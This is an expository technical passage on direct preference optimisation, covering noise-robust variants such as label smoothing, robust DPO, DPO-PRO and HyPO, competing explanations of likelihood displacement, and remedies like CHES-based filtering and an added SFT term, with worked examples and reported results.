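The label-smoothed DPO loss, with smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$, has its minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Its gradient weight is DPO's weight minus $\varepsilon$, so it reaches zero at that margin and turns negative beyond it. Like IPO, label smoothing therefore replaces DPO's infinite target margin with a finite one.

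It does not undo the effect of wrong labels, however. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that subtracts the flipped term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, the robust DPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. Its gradient weight is DPO's weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so for $\varepsilon=0.1$ it never falls below 0.125. On a pair with only one label, the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Robust DPO therefore makes the infinite-margin problem worse on each pair, even though it corrects for noise across the dataset.

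In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the training labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels. With the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

The low scores of label smoothing and IPO in these results need not mean that they overfit. If everyone agrees on a kind of pair and 40% of the labels are then flipped, the best margin for ordinary DPO is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, provided the policy averages over similar pairs. Smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.4$ cuts this margin to 0.08, and IPO's average target shrinks to a fifth of its original value. Both methods keep the policy near the reference model, which lowers reward in a task where the policy should move further away.

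The researchers also used Anthropic's dialogues without adding noise. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and label smoothing by 39.2%. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2-large. The researchers chose $\varepsilon=0.1$ because it worked best for robust DPO and then used it for label smoothing too, which favors robust DPO in the comparison. Still, neither test gives any reason to expect label smoothing to improve on ordinary DPO.

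### DPO-PRO

A fixed $\varepsilon$ has the same value for near-ties and obvious choices. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which gives each pair its own estimate $q$ of the probability that the first answer is better. These estimates can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language model or a reward model's scores.

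DPO-PRO assumes that $q$ may be somewhat wrong and trains against the worst case. For each pair, it replaces $q$ with the probability $p$ that makes the current loss largest, subject to

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$$

The setting $\rho$ limits how far $p$ can move. The solution shifts $p$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ against the policy's current ranking, stopping at 0 or 1. This needs no extra model and hardly any computation.

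With $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.1$, if the policy already favours the first answer, the target drops from 0.8 to 0.67 and the best margin drops from 1.39 to 0.72. For any $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns no preference from a near-tie. Except where $p$ reaches 0 or 1, DPO-PRO equals DPO with the soft label $q$ plus a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ times the size of the margin.

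When $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. By itself, it therefore offers no improvement when each pair has one hard label, which is the case that worried Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues suggest applying label smoothing first with such labels.

To test DPO-PRO, researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. A reward model supplied the preference probabilities, and the researchers then mixed in flipped preferences at two rates. They compared DPO-PRO with ordinary DPO and with Dr. DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) that reweights pairs to limit the effect of flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that a reward model scored above the dataset's preferred answers.

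| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but it comes last when 30% of labels are flipped. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it also trails both other methods at 0% and 30% and leads only at 60%. At 60%, most labels are wrong, so a method can do better just by learning less from them, which makes this result weak evidence of robustness to realistic noise.

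Ordinary DPO held up fairly well with 30% of labels flipped, losing 1.6 points with the reward model and 7.6 with GPT-4o-mini. *ROPO* cites a case in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The damage appears to depend heavily on the task and the kind of noise.

In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must choose whom its staff phone. When 30% of the preference labels were flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 45.0% for DPO. Without flips, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Noisier labels seem unlikely to improve a method by nearly 29 points, so these win rates may themselves be very noisy.

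### When the reference model favours the rejected answer

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. The gap between two answers is the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. If the gap is −10 under the reference model, the rejected answer is about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. If training raises the policy's gap to −2, then $h=8$, and with beta at 0.1 the margin is 0.8. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31, although the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher.

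Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one term of the loss. Writing $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's gap and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, it replaces

$$\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}\quad\text{with}\quad\Delta_\theta-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

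HyPO differs from DPO only when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. HyPO then treats the two answers as equally likely under the reference model. In the example, the weight at a policy gap of −2 becomes $\sigma(0.2)$, or 0.55.

| Policy gap | DPO's weight | HyPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (start) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
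| 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

DPO slows down here but does not stop, and how much it slows depends on beta times the reference gap. With beta at 0.01, the weight at a policy gap of −2 would still be 0.48. With beta at 0.1 and a reference gap of −100, the weight would be below 0.0001, so the pair would contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

Reference models often assign a higher log-probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues compared the two on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the strongest, which had already had preference training, ranked the rejected answer higher in about 45% of pairs. Some of these cases may reflect length rather than bad judgement, since longer answers have lower log-probabilities and the researchers did not correct for this.

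It is also debatable whether stopping early is an error, because the RLHF optimum can itself favour the rejected answer, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. At that optimum, the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by beta. If 70% of people prefer the better answer, the reward difference is 0.85, and with beta at 0.1 and a reference gap of −10, the optimal gap is about −1.5. A policy that stops at −2 is therefore close to the optimum. IPO would settle at −8 in this example, because its target is also measured from the reference gap and averages only 2 above it when 30% of people disagree.

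Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases seems too strong. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the reward difference, so DPO's derivation holds whichever answer ends up more likely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best policy whenever the Bradley-Terry fit has a finite optimum. Still, neither objective guarantees that the policy will rank the preferred answer first. HyPO partly relaxes the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model, to make that ranking more likely.

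In the most controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, using identical settings. The HyPO model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. Its answers also beat the DPO model's in 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4. Training time was practically the same.

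The main results come from a stronger recipe that also uses a better reference model and requires an extra gap of 10 on every pair. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, HyPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 22.6 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 13.9 |
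| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 24.3 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.9 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B Instruct | 50.4 | 55.7 | 35.5 | 38.9 |

The researchers report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO for the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models. The one-line change accounts for only part of this. On the two Llama models, the average AlpacaEval score was 32.1 with DPO, about 36.8 with the one-line change alone and 41.0 with the full recipe. The change alone produced slightly more than half of the gain, which is substantial given that it adds no computation.

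HyPO relies on the labels being right. When the reference model favours the rejected answer because the annotator made a mistake, DPO's fading weight limits the harm, and HyPO removes that protection. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify severe label noise. If a fifth or more of the labels are wrong, many of the mistakes could well be among the pairs that HyPO weights more heavily than DPO does.

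## Why the preferred answer can lose probability

DPO can make a preferred answer less likely even when the label is right and the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. The loss can fall when this happens, but it can also fall when the preferred answer becomes more likely, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training often lowers the probability of both answers.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

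Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the loss improves. They apply the same definition to single pairs. A preferred answer that has lost probability is often still more likely than the rejected one, so the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs can look good throughout.

Displacement can be benign or catastrophic, depending on which answers gain the lost probability. If the preferred answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "It is Paris", a shift to "Paris" is benign, but a shift to "It is Lyon" is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues note that few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic in that setting. They think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

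### One prompt and one token

The simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues reduces DPO to a choice between two tokens. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement. They first ran one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers. Each DPO run then used a single prompt, one preferred token and one rejected token, for 100 steps with beta at 0.1. They made ten runs for each pair of tokens, each with a randomly chosen prompt, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

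The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged across runs. The last column lists tokens that gained probability and differ in meaning from the preferred token.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before the fall | After the fall | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | none |
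| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These drops are measured from each token's peak probability, which usually came after training had started. With OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and then lost most of that gain, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 above its starting point. In four of the six rows, the preferred token finished higher than it began, so comparing the model before and after training would show no displacement in those rows. In the other two (OLMo's "No" and Llama's "Yes"), the preferred token lost nearly all its probability, mostly to other spellings of the same word. A model's vocabulary has separate tokens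 for "yes", "Yes" and each of these with a space in front.

The catastrophic shifts were also brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps, and it rose in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25, " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers. With Llama-3-8B, "No" and "Never" each appeared among the top gainers in only one of five runs. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can push probability towards an opposite answer while the loss improves, but it doesn't show that the probability will stay there.

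Even so, the falls are large enough to rule out several explanations as necessary causes. Other researchers had blamed interference between many training examples, but each of these runs had only one. Shared wording in long answers cannot be responsible, because both answers were one token long. Limited capacity is implausible, because a model with 8 billion parameters had to learn only one preference between two words. The earlier SFT stage is not essential either, since without it Llama's probability for "Sure" still fell from 0.99 to almost zero at some point in training.

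IPO, which gives the gap a finite target, does not prevent displacement either. Under IPO, OLMo's probability for "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. The other drops were between 0.01 and 0.25, but the IPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the DPO runs, so the smaller drops may have little to do with the loss function.

Some of the excluded causes can still make displacement worse. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and another prompt in the dataset teaches the model to prefer "Sure" over "Never". Razin and colleagues show that if "Sure" is already more likely than "Never" on the first prompt too, the second pair usually lowers the probability of "Yes" on the first prompt. Raising the probability of "Sure" on one prompt also raises it on similar prompts, at the expense of "Yes", even though the two pairs do not contradict each other.

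### How shared features cancel

The explanation starts with the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{W_z\cdot h}}{\sum_{z'}e^{W_{z'}\cdot h}}$$

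For two single-token answers, the denominators cancel when one subtracts the log-probabilities:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})\cdot h$$

Gradient descent widens this gap by moving the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Any feature the two tokens share cancels out in this subtraction.

Consider, as an example, a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional unembeddings. The preferred token has the vector (3, 1) and the rejected token (3, 0), so their difference is (0, 1). The third token's vector has 2 as its second number, and the three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Moving one unit in the direction of the difference changes each token's logit by the second number in its vector. To first order, the softmax then subtracts the probability-weighted average of these changes, which is $0.5\times1+0.1\times0+0.4\times2=1.3$.

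| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Rejected | (3, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Third | (−3, 2) | 0.4 | 2 | +0.7 |

Per unit of movement, the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected tokens grows by 1, which is the aim of DPO, but the preferred token's log-probability falls by 0.3. These rates are exact only for very small steps. A step of 0.1 takes the three probabilities to about 0.484, 0.088 and 0.428.

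One can read the first number in each vector as a measure of negation, with "No" and "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −3. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes the negation, and "Yes" aligns better with the remainder than "No" does. Real unembeddings also tend to encode meaning in their directions. Razin and colleagues split $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$ into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every model and pair in the table of probability drops, so unrelated or opposite tokens can easily gain probability.

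The worked case changes only the hidden state. If training also updates the unembeddings at the same rate, the preferred token's log-probability gains an extra

$$\big(1-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2=0.6\,\|h\|^2$$

This term is never negative. The three probabilities in the example imply a hidden state of about (0.31, 1.61), so the term comes to about 1.6 and outweighs the loss of 0.3. Displacement can therefore occur only if the push through the hidden state outweighs this term. A LoRA set-up that leaves the unembeddings frozen removes the protective term, which is one reason to suspect that adapters could make displacement worse. That is only an inference from a simplified model in which each hidden state can move freely, whereas in a real network all hidden states depend on the same weights.

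### Longer answers and the CHES score

An answer of many tokens has a hidden state at each position, from which the model predicts the next token. Razin and colleagues show that the preferred answer's fate then also depends on how closely the two answers' hidden states align. They summarise this in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states used to predict the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

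$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the two answers are more similar and that training is expected to push the preferred answer's probability down more strongly. With $H_w=(2,1)$, a rejected answer at $(3,1)$ scores $7-5=2$, while one at $(-1,2)$ scores $0-5=-5$.

In the exact formula, each inner product between two hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. CHES simplifies this formula considerably by setting every coefficient to one and leaving out the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues justify this by noting that over 69% of the coefficients are positive on average, across three models and two datasets, but up to 31% still do not have the sign the score assumes.

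The CHES score still works well in practice. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the inner product of their final hidden states, did not predict the outcome.

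Part of this success may come from the length of the answers. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. In the high-scoring pairs the researchers inspected, the rejected answer was often longer. Dividing by the answers' lengths removes this bias, and the researchers used this normalized score to filter training data.

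### Shared tokens and entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a more general condition without assuming anything about the network's last layer. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. After one small step of gradient descent on a single pair, the changes are approximately

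$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$. Each answer's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$, which the researchers call gradient entanglement.

If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it. If it lies between them, both answers lose probability when the rejected answer has the larger gradient, and both gain when the preferred answer does. For example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the preferred answer changes by $4-5=-1$ and the rejected one by $5-9=-4$, in units of $C$. The three-token case follows the same rule. Its squared lengths with respect to the hidden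 state are 5.85 and 7.45 and its inner product is 6.15, which gives the same changes of −0.3 and −1.3.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both tended to rise with Mistral 7B and both fell with Llama-3 8B. They also report that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which would explain why both log-probabilities so often fall together.

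Wording common to both answers is one reason the gradients align. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse two answers that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle. The tokens before the difference have the same context in both answers, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. The preferred token gains probability where the answers differ. The later tokens are identical in both answers but follow slightly different text, and the preferred answer loses probability on them. The analysis assumes that each of these later tokens is more likely after the preferred wording than after the rejected wording. A less likely token has a larger gradient, so the downward push from the rejected answer outweighs the upward push from the preferred one. The preferred answer loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

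They tested this on GPT-2 small with labels for the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the preferred answer rose. It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the words shared by both answers were almost parallel. The results followed the predicted order, but the measured inner product was never large enough for the formula to predict a fall. The researchers suggest that the approximation for small steps may be too loose.

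### When the rejected answer is already unlikely

Two other accounts put more weight on how probable the rejected answer is to begin with. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies of DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing that answer, and dispersion of the lost probability to unseen answers. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find

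$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability is 100 times the size of the derivative with respect to the preferred probability. As the rejected probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit (for beta below 1) and the preferred answer's derivative vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO loses its ability to steer the preferred answer, whose probability then tends to fall too because the two answers share many tokens.

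This derivation is weaker than it looks because training does not adjust probabilities directly. The loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite, at $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$, and both shrink as the margin grows. The explosion comes from differentiating with respect to probabilities instead. Yan and colleagues' argument that reward models are free of the problem also depends on the choice of variable. They differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to its rewards and find the derivatives balanced, but DPO's derivatives with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. The tendencies may still be real, since an unlikely answer can have a larger gradient with respect to the weights.

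Their toy experiment does show all three. A small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts, and two of the ten never appeared in the preference data. The probability of the preferred answers first rose and later declined, while the two unseen answers became more likely. The effect was mild when both answers in a pair started with a probability of 0.12, which represented on-policy data (answers the policy itself would write). A starting probability of 0.02 represented off-policy data from other sources. The network trained on the same few pairs for 500 epochs, whereas DPO on a language model typically lasts about one.

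Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain more clearly why unlikely rejected answers cause trouble. Taken alone, a gradient step against a rejected token lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gets the largest boost. After normalisation, it can take probability from every other token, not only the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

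The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens, first against the least likely token and then against the most likely one.

| Token | Starting probability | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing against D lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.10, almost all of it taken from B and C. If the preferred answer is B or C, it therefore loses probability. Pushing against A raises the probability of every other token. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token becomes less likely and the likeliest other token becomes more likely. They describe the other effects as trends, including that the squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked. In their DPO runs, none of the answers they tracked became more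 likely, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones. Longer SFT beforehand made the decline worse, which fits that trend if SFT makes the distribution more peaked.

The table leaves out DPO's simultaneous push in favour of the preferred answer. When both answers are single tokens, adding that push cancels the boost to all the other logits, so only the preferred logit rises and only the rejected logit falls. Razin and colleagues prove that in this case the preferred answer can never lose probability if the hidden state is fixed, so squeezing alone cannot explain their results. Squeezing may still matter in longer answers, because after the first token where the answers differ, the pushes for and against act on different contexts and need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated there and leave the detailed analysis to later work.

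Some later papers blur this distinction. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, although the first is a proposed cause of the second. It traces the effect to prediction errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the preferred one. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but the paper argues that the reduction is often too small to make them harmless.

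### Where the explanations disagree

In all four explanations, displacement comes from lowering the probability of the rejected answer, and none depends on using an adapter or a very large model. They differ on which preference pairs are likely to cause displacement and which outputs gain the lost probability.

| Account | The preferred answer falls most when | The lost probability goes to |
|---|---|---|
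| Embedding geometry (Razin and colleagues) | the two answers have similar hidden states | answers aligned with the difference between the two |
| Gradient entanglement (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues) | the gradients align and the rejected answer's is larger | not specified |
| 3D-properties (Yan and colleagues) | the rejected answer is unlikely and falls fast | unseen answers, at random |
| Squeezing effect (Ren and Sutherland) | the rejected answer is unlikely and the distribution is peaked | the answer the model already favours most |

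The first two explanations are largely compatible, since the geometry of the embeddings is one reason gradients align. For single-token answers, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability rises if the hidden state is frozen. Razin and colleagues also predict a rise under that assumption, so the fall they observed does not contradict the proof.

The single-token experiments count against either of the other two accounts being a complete explanation. The probability of Llama's "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, although squeezing should have kept the most likely token's probability high. The lost probability also went almost entirely to other spellings of "yes" rather than dispersing at random.

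*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a fifth argument, that the fall is inevitable because KL divergence is never negative. The average log-ratio of answers sampled from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it must drop below zero as soon as the policy changes. But that average covers all of the reference model's answers, good and bad. The preferred ones can rise while the others fall further, as happened in the groups of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest CHES scores.

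The accounts also give different advice about on-policy data. Ren and Sutherland expect it to help, as do Yan and colleagues, because the policy rarely assigns low probability to its own answers. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. With the smaller model, the share of answers that earned full marks from GPT-4 rose from 32.2% to 37.1% after DPO on the model's own answers, but fell to 26.8% when both answers in each pair came from elsewhere. With the larger model, the share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own answers and to 46.6% with outside answers. The outside rejected answers came from a weaker model, so the two sets of pairs differed in quality as well as origin.

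CHES depends on how similar the two answers are, whichever model produced them. Answers sampled from the same policy may well resemble each other. Razin and colleagues found severe displacement with on-policy data when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests, because most pairs consisted of two refusals. Sampling from the policy therefore gives little protection unless the two answers differ in substance.

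## Ways to keep probability on the preferred answer

To keep preferred answers from losing probability, a developer can change the preference pairs or the loss. Razin and colleagues compared one remedy of each kind in safety training, where displacement did obvious harm.

### Training to refuse that made models comply

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They took 435 such requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and used about 370 for training and 65 for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

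After one pass over these pairs, Llama refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. The drops on the test requests were similar. For example, after training, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, which it had twice declined to write before training. The reward model's scoring probably did not cause the drops, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

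For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training on two similar answers made the preferred one less likely and answers of the opposite kind more likely. When the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates fell much as they had on the full dataset.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and used 5e-6, the largest at which the loss ended lower than it began. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* repeats the Gemma experiment at 1e-6 with half the batch size. There, DPO lowered refusals only from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training requests, and from 47 to 46 out of 65 on the test requests. Displacement can undo safety training, but a drop of 41 points probably requires an unusually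 high learning rate.

### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

The first remedy was to discard pairs whose answers were too similar. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by length-normalised CHES score and kept the lowest 5%, or about 18 pairs. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score high, so the filter tended to keep pairs with one of each. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

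The second remedy was to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Adding the preferred answer's negative log-likelihood to the loss, with weight $\lambda$, raises that answer's weight in the gradient from $\beta\sigma(-m)$ to $\beta\sigma(-m)+\lambda$ and leaves the rejected answer's weight unchanged. DPO's own weight shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, but $\lambda$ stays constant, so the added term keeps favouring the preferred answer. Several earlier methods use such a term, and Meta used one to train Llama 3. Razin and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest refusal rate on the training requests, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

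Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The table shows how the preferred answers' average log-probability changed.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

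The remedy that produced more refusals left the preferred answers much less likely than before. The lost probability plausibly went to other refusals. A model can decline a request in many ways, so the log-probability of one wording is a poor measure of how likely the model is to refuse overall.

The human-labelled pairs each contained one refusal and one non-refusal, written by a variety of models. DPO on these pairs caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. However, the researchers trained on them with a learning rate of 1e-6, five times lower than in the other runs, so the better data may be only part of the reason.

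Filtering takes little compute, since CHES scores require only a single pass through the dataset and no training, but it discarded at least 85% of the pairs here. Removing fewer pairs may be enough at a lower learning rate. In the repeat on Gemma, removing half of the pairs raised refusals to 84.6% on the training requests and to 51 out of 65 on the test requests.

### The balance between the two pushes

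The SFT term protects the preferred answer by changing the relative strength of the two pushes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how much change is needed. As before, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. For any loss that depends only on those two log-probabilities, a training step moves the weights in the direction

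$$d_w\,g_w-d_l\,g_l$$

The loss determines only the two numbers $d_w$ and $d_l$, which are the strengths of the push for the preferred answer and the push against the rejected one. In DPO and IPO they are always equal. For a small step, the answers' log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$d_w\|g_w\|^2-d_l\,(g_w\cdot g_l)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_w\,(g_w\cdot g_l)-d_l\|g_l\|^2$$

Developers would like the first to be at least zero and the second at most zero. If the inner product is positive, this requires

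$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. For the earlier pair, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it, so both answers lose probability. With a ratio of 1.5, the preferred answer gains 1 unit and the rejected one loses 1.5. Above 1.8, both answers gain probability.

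With beta at 0.1, the DPO weight starts at 0.05, so an SFT weight $\lambda$ between 0.0125 and 0.04 initially puts this pair inside the band. But $\lambda$ stays fixed while the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the ratio eventually rises above the band and training begins to raise the probability of the rejected answer as well. The band also narrows as the two gradients become more alike. If the cosine between them is 0.99, the band's upper end is only 2% above its lower end.

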